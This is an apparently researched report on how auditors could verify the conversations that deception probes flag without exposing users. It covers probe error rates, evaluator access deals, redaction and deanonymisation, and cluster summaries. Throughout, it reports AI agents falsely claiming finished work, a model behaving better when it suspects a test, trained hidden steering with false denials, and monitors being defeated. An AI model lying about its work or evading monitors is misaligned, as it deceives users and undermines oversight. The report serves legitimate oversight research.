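# Showing outside auditors the user conversations that a model's internal probes flag, without exposing the users

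## What a probe flags and what an auditor is asked to confirm

A developer, the company that trains and runs a large language model and holds its users' conversations, can monitor the model's internal computation with probes while people use it. A probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside the model and returns a score. Researchers have trained probes to detect several kinds of trouble, including deception by the model, as when an AI agent reports that it finished a job it never did. A developer can run such a probe over all its traffic and pick out the conversations that score high.

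The developer may then want to tell a regulator or its customers that the monitoring works. An auditor, a person or body outside the developer who checks such claims, needs more than the developer's word. The most direct evidence is the flagged conversations, but users wrote those in private. How much of this evidence an auditor should get, and in what form, depends partly on how probes work and how often they err.

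### From activations to a score

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bases a cost estimate on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, which produces about 188,000 numbers for each token. The system normally uses these numbers once and then discards them (*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work), but a probe reads them first.

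The simplest kind is the linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and converts the total into a score:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold the developer chose, the system flags the conversation. A conversation has many tokens, so the system also needs a rule for combining their scores. Cunningham and colleagues keep a running average, which stops a single stray token from triggering a flag. By their estimate, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for screening with a small separate language model, so a developer can probe every conversation and not just a sample.

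The weights come from labelled examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) follow a method from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They feed the model a factual statement ("The blue whale is the...") as though it were the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activations at every token of the answer except the last five, which could reveal whether the statement turns out to be true. Then they use logistic regression to find the weights that best distinguish the two conditions. Because the answer is identical in both, any difference the probe detects must come from the instruction. Each training set contains about 200 facts, none of them from users.

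Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, work on a larger scale, with 163,016 labelled transcripts and probes that take input from many layers and tokens at once. Because deception usually implies intent, which is hard to establish in a machine, they train the probes to detect only "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. This definition excludes statements that are misleading but true.

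An auditor who reads the full text of a flagged conversation could still be unable to say whether the flag was right. When an agent reports that a test passed and its log shows that the test failed, the transcript is enough to check the flag. But when a model denies having a hidden goal, the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from another, and the auditor can tell which only by knowing how the model was trained or by questioning it carefully.

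### Probes on live traffic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published accounts of probes in everyday use to detect misuse by users. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They chose a threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 1.23% of very long ones. It missed 8.58% of short attacks and 42.46% of those that another model had rewritten into innocent-looking stories. A plain linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of the attacks hidden in very long inputs, because a few harmful lines barely move the average.

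Anthropic's system puts a linear probe in front of a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. The probe therefore sent on roughly 110 queries for each one the system marked for refusal. A developer could truthfully report either percentage as its "flag rate", so an auditor has to know which one the developer means.

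Unlike a misuse probe, which fires on something the user appears to be attempting, an honesty probe fires on the model's conduct, so the user in a flagged conversation may have done nothing wrong. In one example from *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of 477 everyday office and household tasks for AI agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clear out a Gmail account. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that all the eligible threads were gone. If the account had been real, the flagged transcript could have contained its owner's mail, and the owner would have been the person misled. A developer that shows an outsider a misuse case can at least point to a suspected breach of its terms of use, but it has no such argument in a case like this.

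### How often deception probes are wrong

Standard measures of a probe's accuracy include recall, which is the share of real cases it catches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. A third measure, AUROC, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

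Apollo Research reported in 2025 that its linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. They then compared models instructed to lie with models they had trained to lie. On the instructed models, the probes and a related classifier reached a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing.

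Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe, which had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, wrongly flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson with a motive to hide the truth. A probe they trained specifically on overt lies did not flag that answer. People often ask chatbots for stories and role-play, so false alarms like these would affect ordinary users' conversations.

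The newest probes do much better. Those of Hollinsworth and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs in which some agents secretly pursue a second task. They were also tested on eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and scored above 0.90 on five but only 0.63 on one. The operating points call for some caution because the team set its thresholds on the same SHADE-Arena data it used to measure recall. The team also acknowledges that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

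A probe with a high AUROC can also detect poorly at the strict thresholds a busy service needs. The probe for false claims in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, but it catches only 18.9% of deceptive runs when its threshold is set to flag 1% of neutral turns. It catches 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. These figures come from only 37 deceptive runs. The probe also read the activations of a different model replaying Gemini's transcripts, so a developer probing its own model might do better. None of these studies measured a deception probe on live user conversations.

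### Ten million conversations

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs an honesty probe over 10 million conversations, and the model deceives the user in 1 of every 10,000. The probe catches 90% of those deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception occurred | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No deception | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
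| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged conversations in which the flagged behaviour occurred, is 900 divided by 10,899, or about 8%. If the developer hands over all the flagged transcripts, most of the users it exposes will have been flagged by mistake.

This case favors the probe because it assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% at which researchers usually report recall. At 1%, and with the corrected recall of 73.2% for Apollo Research's probe, the same traffic would yield 100,722 flags, of which 732 would be true, a precision of 0.7%.

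The frequency of deception is a guess, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on it. In *AgentDecept*, the share of runs that the judge called deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those tasks deliberately put agents under pressure and are a poor guide to ordinary use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a detector with the same 90% detection rate and 0.1% false positive rate, applied to fraud attempts that make up 1 in 1,000 interactions. Its flags are correct 47.4% of the time, compared with about a twelfth of the time at the frequency assumed here for deception, although its AUROC is the same in both settings.

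A developer can raise precision by passing the probe's flags to a second classifier that uses more compute, as Anthropic does for misuse. Fewer innocent conversations would then reach the auditor. But the second classifier would also make mistakes, and the auditor would have to check those too.

### What there is to confirm, and what could be handed over

An auditor can most easily confirm the flag rate, which in the example is 10,899 in 10 million, or 0.11%. This requires the two counts, the threshold, and some assurance that the probe ran on all the traffic.

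Precision is harder to confirm because someone has to judge whether the model deceived the user in the flagged conversations, but a sample of them is enough. If a reader could judge every case correctly, 400 flagged conversations drawn at random would be enough to estimate a precision of 8% to within about three percentage points.

The number of misses is even harder to confirm. The 100 missed cases are among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, about one in 100,000, so an auditor who read a thousand of those at random would almost certainly find none. Estimating misses therefore takes other methods. Finally, the auditor is asked to confirm whether the developer dismissed each flag as a false alarm, told the user, or changed the model. Most of the evidence for this is in the developer's internal records, which the auditor has to be able to match to the flags.

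Transcripts, summaries or probe scores could support these claims. Transcripts contain the most information but also reveal the most about users. Summaries keep the gist of a conversation and can leave out who the user was, but the auditor then has to trust whoever or whatever wrote them. Scores, one number per conversation, are enough to recompute the flag rate at any threshold, but not to check whether any particular flag was correct.

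Activations would let the auditor run the probe again and check that the scores are genuine. But a 1,000-token conversation produces 188 million numbers (188,000 per token), which the developer would have to store or regenerate by running the conversation through the model again. Activations also aren't anonymous, since researchers can recover text from some kinds of activation data.

Existing proposals for auditor access say little about any of this, because they start from the model and not from its users. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels:

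- AL1: the evaluator can query the model and see its outputs, and gets minimal information about it.
- AL2: the evaluator also gets limited access to the internals, such as output probabilities or some activations, and substantial information.
- AL3: the evaluator has full access, including activations and the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information.

The paper sorts access by how deeply evaluators can examine the model, how much information they get about it, and how much time they have. It has no separate category for user conversations. According to the paper, outside evaluators in practice can often only query the model, and two of them had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

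Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the audit group AVERI, recommends that outside evaluators get at least the model's activations, and the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary. These activations would come from the evaluators' own tests, which involve no private data. Auditing a probe on test prompts alone would therefore avoid exposing users' conversations.

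This may not be enough because, as Apollo Research itself argues, recent models can often tell a test from real use and behave better when they suspect a test. When Apollo and OpenAI deleted the passages in which the model o3 reasoned that it might be under evaluation, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. If a model acts differently under test, a deception probe's record on test prompts is weak evidence of how well the probe works in live use. The probe's live error rates therefore have to be measured at least partly on real traffic.

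No developer is publicly known to have shown an outside auditor user conversations that an honesty probe flagged, although recent agreements to embed outside evaluators in AI companies could change that. The companies have published only overall rates from probes on their traffic.

There are four main positions on what an auditor should get. The first is that the auditor should read the flagged transcripts, with names and other identifying details removed. The second is to release only cluster summaries, which are short machine-written descriptions of groups of similar conversations, each with the size of its group. The third, which is stricter, is to release only counts and other statistics, with random noise added under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published output. The fourth is to keep the conversations where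 they are and let the auditor send in tests to run inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents are meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator.

These positions differ on whether the auditor could detect that the developer had left something out, what data-protection law allows a developer to share, and how much traffic enterprise contracts prevent anyone from examining. An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues suggests how much the contracts could matter. They trained a model to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so, but only when its instructions marked the user as an enterprise customer. In the enterprise conversations, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. The model behaved normally for free users, and the probe flagged 2% of its denials, no more than chance,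 so an auditor who could see only those users' conversations would have found almost no sign of the steering or the false denials.

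## Letting auditors read the flagged transcripts

The case for letting an auditor read flagged conversations is that a false statement and the facts that contradict it often appear in different parts of the exchange, so someone has to compare them to identify deception. A developer can either have the auditor read the transcripts in its own offices or remove identifying details and send the transcripts out.

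### What a summary can lose

Suppose a user asks an agent to get prices from three suppliers and recommend the cheapest. The agent's log shows that it contacted only one, but its final message says it compared all three. A second model then summarizes the conversation in one sentence, stating that the user wanted a price comparison and that the assistant compared three suppliers and recommended one. The summary repeats the false claim because the second model relied on the agent's own account. An auditor who saw only the summary would mark the flag as a false alarm.

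The developer could instruct the summarising model to check each claim against the log. The auditor would then depend on that model's ability to recognise deception, which is close to what the audit has to test.

When most flags are wrong, a machine judge's errors can greatly inflate the reported precision. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues used a language model to find private information in chatbot conversations, and its labels matched those of human experts 77.5% of the time. Judging deception is a different task, but the same accuracy can illustrate the problem. Of every 100 flags in the earlier example, about 8 are correct. A judge that is right 77.5% of the time would confirm about 6 of those 8 and about 21 of the 92 false alarms, for a total of 27. The developer could then, in good faith, report a precision of 27% when the true figure is about 8%.

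Human readers make mistakes too. One who judged 95% of cases correctly would still estimate a rate of 12% when the true rate was 8%. But with the full text, two people can read each conversation separately and a third can settle their disagreements. An auditor can also count under more than one definition. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes only on knowing falsehoods, while a consumer regulator might also care about statements that are true but misleading. Someone reading the transcripts can report both totals, but a summary written to the developer's definition may omit the details needed for the other count.

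Auditors need not read many users' conversations to estimate precision. The necessary sample of 400 would take 67 hours to read at ten minutes each, or less than two days for a team of six, while all 10,899 flagged conversations in the example would take about 1,800 hours. Even so, a stranger would read the conversations of around 367 of the 400 users because of a false alarm.

### Reading on the developer's premises

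In the on-site version, the auditor reads the sample on the developer's computers, records a verdict on each conversation and leaves with the totals. The auditor can also question the staff who handled a flag, or ask them to run the model again on the same conversation. That helps when the auditor can't judge a case from the text alone, such as when the model denies having a hidden goal.

AI companies began to admit outside evaluators on roughly these lines in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

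According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

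Accounts of the agreement differ on whether METR can see customer data. An earlier version of the Reuters story, also carried by CNA, lists customer data among the things Anthropic may redact from METR's publications, which would suggest that METR can see the data but can't publish it. In the later version, customer data is "off limits". Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's post at length, supports the stricter reading. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

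Companies sometimes use "customer data" to mean only the data of business clients. In its ordinary sense, the phrase includes anyone's chats with Claude. Under that reading, METR's team can't read a flagged user conversation, even in Anthropic's offices.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Its post, quoted at length in the newsletter thezvi, describes the first assessments as focused on alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use". The material differs by assessor:

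| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of training and evaluation runs, and monitoring records for that run |
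| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs, and the models' raw reasoning |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internals | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Transcripts from these training runs show the model working on tasks the developer chose. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to "a large number of transcripts from previous training and evaluation runs" but warns that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

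Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly agreed to show an auditor its users' flagged conversations. Anthropic excludes customer data, and OpenAI's published terms cover only training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI does use consumer chats to improve its models unless the user opts out, and Apollo Research will see selected training data, so some user text could still reach OpenAI's assessors. But an assessor could not learn anything from that text about how a probe performs on live traffic.

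Employees' conversations with a model could partly substitute for users' conversations. OpenAI, for instance, can tell its employees that outsiders may read what they write to a model. An auditor could then measure a probe's precision on those conversations without exposing any member of the public. The probe's precision might be different on public conversations, because an AI company's staff probably write more code and less fiction than the public does, and fiction is one of the things that deception probes wrongly flag. The rate of real deception could also differ.

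Two tests suggest that auditors could do useful work on monitoring if companies let them. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of monitors but have not settled its scope. This is the closest thing to an audit of flagged conversations that OpenAI or Anthropic has announced.

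### Access, publication and the auditors' own secrecy

Critics of OpenAI's programme mainly object that it is too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

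Slack and the staff may be an auditor's only way to learn why someone closed a flag on a conversation.

Under the publication terms, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. For example, an auditor who heard from an engineer that the team had stopped reviewing flags in August would need the company's confirmation or the review records to publish that.

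OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property. Transluce agreed to let OpenAI review its findings in advance and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

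An auditor could redact users' words from a published report without losing much. The public needs to know how many conversations the auditor read, how they were chosen and how many contained deception, and the auditor can report all of this without quoting users. Disputes over publishing the probe's threshold or flag rate would be harder to resolve, because a developer could call these figures confidential on the grounds that they might help someone evade the monitor.

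Accounts differ on how much control the companies want over publication. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, citing two people familiar with the talks, said both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

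The same story describes a case where being on site helped. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. Both organisations also acknowledged that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.

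Users would have to rely on the auditor's discretion. METR says it assigns information to six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see that model's outputs, and they refer to an unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda" even among themselves. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations. METR also restricts most logins to approved devices, monitors activity logs for unauthorised access, and records slips and near-misses.

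METR built these measures mainly to protect developers' secrets. Many would protect users equally well, but some would need to change. For example, a codename hides which company's model a researcher is testing, but it doesn't hide a user's name in the transcript.

No auditor can promise perfect security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later systematically probed its public-facing infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. If METR had held thousands of private conversations on its own systems, they would have been an obvious target. Keeping the conversations on the developer's machines avoids creating a second copy that attackers could steal.

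### Taking out the identifiers

If a developer sends transcripts to outside auditors, it first has to find the details that identify people. Mollaeefar and colleagues combined two common techniques. They first used fixed patterns and validity checks to find items with a regular form, such as email addresses, phone numbers and US Social Security numbers. They then had a language model look for what the patterns missed, such as a health problem mentioned in passing or a clue to where someone lives. A third technique, named-entity recognition, uses a trained model to mark names of people, places and organisations.

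The developer then decides what to replace each item with, and the choice can affect the verdict. Suppose an agent tells its user that it sent an invoice to Ms Ortega, but the log shows that it went to Mr Lind. If the filter replaces both names with "[NAME]", the auditor can't tell that the statement was false. Consistent labels such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" preserve the contradiction, but they can also make people easier to identify because they link all the clues about each person. If the labels also stay the same across conversations, readers can combine clues from separate chats.

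Some systems generate the labels with a hash function, which turns an item into a fixed string of characters that is hard to reverse. Mollaeefar and colleagues used such placeholders. An ordinary hash protects a phone number poorly, since a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as only the developer has the key.

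Any filter will miss some identifiers, and small error rates accumulate over a transcript. Take a filter that catches 97% of them and a transcript that contains ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about 26% of such transcripts would still contain at least one identifier. In a sample of 400, that is 105 transcripts. With thirty identifiers each, the share rises to 60%. To bring it down to 1% with ten identifiers, the filter would have to catch 99.9% of them.

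Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a filter that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again. The filter misses an average of 0.3 identifiers per transcript regardless of how the errors are distributed. But the share of transcripts with at least one missed identifier could range from 3%, if each of those exposed all ten, to 30%, if each exposed only one.

An ordinary chat may contain far fewer than ten identifiers. Mollaeefar and colleagues studied 100,342 conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini that users had shared through public links, and found private information that posed a privacy risk in only 8%. If those 8% had ten identifiers each and the rest had none, the filter would miss at least one identifier in about 2% of all transcripts, or eight or nine in a sample of 400.

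But people who create a public link may have chosen to share their tamer conversations, and flagged conversations may not resemble the average. Conversations longer than 15,000 characters posed a privacy risk 2.5 times as often as short ones. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. An agent typically reports on its work near the end, so a developer who cuts the last part would also remove the statement that the auditor has to check. And an agent that works through someone's inbox can fill a transcript with the names and addresses of people who never used the model.

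### Project Lily

OpenAI already uses a filter like this before it shows users' chats to people outside the company. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to improve the model's answers. The contractors don't see usernames. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, they summarise what the user wanted, then rate several versions of the chatbot's reply from one to seven.

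A model called Privacy Filter first removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that it can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in shorter conversations. These give the filter less context to determine whether "Paris" is a city or a person.

Each conversation also comes with a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's earlier dealings with ChatGPT that can include personal circumstances and sometimes a location. The summary is an obvious thing for a privacy reviewer to delete, but if ChatGPT had those details when it answered, an auditor may need them to tell whether it said something it had reason to think false. For example, if ChatGPT recommended a dish with peanuts as safe to a user whose summary mentioned a peanut allergy, the recommendation would look harmless to an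 auditor who couldn't see the summary.

Project Lily weakens the objection that an audit would let strangers read users' conversations. Hundreds of contractors already read some of them, and six people examining 400 transcripts would add little to that. This doesn't mean users have agreed to it. Cox quotes a person who works with the prompts and doubts that users imagine a contractor analysing their chats, and in some of the conversations the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange secret. OpenAI pointed to a page on its website stating that people may review content to "improve model performance", which is a different purpose from an outside audit.

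OpenAI and Anthropic also draw the chats they review from different groups of users. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* explains that OpenAI's setting is on by default for consumers and off for business and education customers. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews only the chats of people who have switched on a setting to help improve its models, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses, according to The Insider's Russian account of the investigation, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. An auditor limited to chats covered by such settings would see only users who opted in or never opted out, and the model might behave differently with everyone else.

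### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A lawsuit has forced OpenAI to hand over a much larger set of de-identified chats. The New York Times and other publishers sued the company for copyright infringement in federal court in New York, and asked for ChatGPT logs to see how often the model had reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million conversations, but later proposed to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the conversations that appeared relevant.

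Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after de-identifying it. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. In December Wang declined to reconsider, relying on the de-identification and a protective order that restricts who may see the logs and how they may use them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

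The publishers' position resembles an auditor's. They didn't want the company whose conduct was at issue to decide which conversations counted as evidence, and the court gave them the full sample. But the court could order production and punish misuse, whereas an auditor usually has only a contract. The scale is also very different. At the 2% rate estimated above, 20 million transcripts would include more than 400,000 with a surviving identifier.

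### What remains in the text

Even a filter that worked perfectly would leave details that point to a person. Place, age, occupation and employer, which researchers call quasi-identifiers, each apply to many people but may single one out in combination. If one in 2,000 residents of a city of one million works for a particular company, the company employs 500 of them. If one resident in 10,000 has a particular disease, and the disease is unrelated to where people work, the expected number of those 500 who have it is 0.05. A user who mentions the city, the employer and the disease is therefore very likely the only person who fits all three.

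Life events can identify a user in much the same way. A relative or former colleague would immediately recognise a user who writes about a divorce, a move and a new job within one month, even without a name. The user's style, including habitual misspellings and favourite phrases, also remains in the transcript unless the developer has another model rewrite the text. Rewriting would damage the evidence, because whether a statement was false often depends on its exact wording.

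Redaction can miss private information in user conversations. The WildChat dataset contains one million ChatGPT conversations from users who consented to its collection, and its creators redacted it with named-entity recognition before release. Mollaeefar and colleagues cite later work by Mireshghallah and others that found many private disclosures still in the text.

Language models have made such clues much easier to exploit. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who uses a few harmless facts about someone to find that person's record in a sanitised collection, then reads whatever else the record contains. On a set of medical case descriptions, a commercial Microsoft Azure tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information.

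Tianshi Li (2026) tried the attack on real people in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. Anthropic had published interviews that an AI interviewer conducted with professionals, without their names. Li took 24 of the interviews with scientists and used widely available language models with web search to look for the work they described. For six interviews, Li found specific publications and so their authors, and in some cases could identify the interviewee. The interviews are fairly similar in form to chatbot transcripts, although scientists who discuss published research are easier to trace than most people.

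Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested matching on a larger scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They gave a language model two collections of texts by pseudonymous authors and had it match texts by the same person. The model first extracted identifying details from each author's text. A search then found likely matches, and the model compared the best candidates and rejected weak ones. In one test they linked accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, and in another they split a Reddit user's history in two and tried to rejoin it. Their best result recovered 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, while the best method without a language model recovered almost none.

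Most of these attacks used more information than a typical chat provides. A Reddit history can run to hundreds of posts, while a question about a spreadsheet formula may reveal nothing about who asked it. The attacker also needs something to match against, such as a public profile. The risk is therefore concentrated in long, personal conversations, where an undetected lie by the model could also do the user the most harm.

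The results also bear on how long a de-identified transcript stays safe. Once a copy has left the developer, its protection depends on the tools available to whoever holds it, now or in ten years. The law has its own tests for whether such a transcript still counts as personal data.

### Copies, names and recognition

Reading on site prevents attacks of this kind more effectively than redaction does. An auditor at a locked-down computer can't search the web for matching details, feed the conversations to a language model, or take a copy home for someone else to analyse. But unless the developer has redacted the transcripts, the auditor sees every name. AI evaluators are a small professional community, and many of their colleagues use AI heavily, so an auditor could easily come across someone they know.

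Redaction protects well against that sort of accidental recognition, and it limits the harm if a transcript leaks. It also lets the auditor work independently, with a copy of the evidence, so they can reread a difficult case months later or show it to a specialist in medicine or law. On site, the developer controls the building and the timetable, and may control who is in the room. The same Reuters report describes proposals to have lab employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, to protect intellectual property.

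A developer can let an auditor read flagged transcripts while protecting users by redacting the transcripts and keeping them on the developer's machines. When a verdict depends on a missing detail, such as whether two placeholders stand for the same person, the auditor could ask to see only that detail. But the developer would run the redaction filter, and a filter that removes too much could delete the evidence of a lie along with the names. The auditor would therefore need to compare a few randomly chosen redacted transcripts with the originals. This would fully expose a small number of users so that the auditor could rely on redacted transcripts for the rest.

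## Showing auditors only summaries of grouped conversations

An auditor could also learn about flagged conversations from cluster summaries, without anyone reading the conversations. The developer could then include every flagged conversation in the summaries, and no stranger would read the chats of users the probe had flagged by mistake.

In 2026, Anthropic tried showing outside researchers only summaries of grouped conversations, though a probe had not flagged the conversations. Its August post on the results argued that outsiders who study how people use AI have had two poor options: the companies' own analyses, which often address the companies' questions rather than the researchers', and public datasets, which are skewed towards casual use (Anthropic, 2026). In Anthropic's programme, researchers wrote their own questions about real traffic, and nobody inside or outside the company read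 the conversations to answer them.

### From conversations to clusters

The tool behind the programme is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the process has six steps:

1. A small language model answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic calls each question a facet. The instructions tell the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
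2. For open-ended answers, an embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Multiple-choice and numerical answers skip this stage, and Clio simply counts them.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into k clusters. It assigns each list to the nearest of k centre points, moves each centre to the average of the lists assigned to it, and repeats.
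4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few user accounts.
5. A larger model reads 50 answers drawn at random from the cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
6. Another model scores each description for privacy from 1, which means it could identify an individual, to 5, which means it identifies nobody. Clio removes descriptions that score 1 or 2. A score of 3 means that the text might narrow the search to a few thousand people.

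The model that writes the descriptions sees only the short answers from the first step. This protects users, but a false statement that those answers omit can't appear in the descriptions.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the short answers and none of the cluster descriptions. A language model also did this scoring, so the test could have missed the same kinds of leak as the check built into Clio.

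Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the computing costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, so processing the 10,899 flagged conversations in the earlier example would cost about $5.

### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how the company ran the programme. A Stanford lab studied how people work with AI, an Oxford lab studied how they feel while using it, and METR studied how much time coding agents save. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Anthropic excluded business traffic, so all the conversations came from consumer accounts.

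The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the questions. After that, Anthropic ran them on Claude traffic, and its staff checked every cluster by hand before releasing the results.

By contract, Anthropic could review the research only for user privacy, information that might help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could otherwise publish what they liked. Anthropic altered or removed a small share of the open-ended clusters in each study:

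| Study | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

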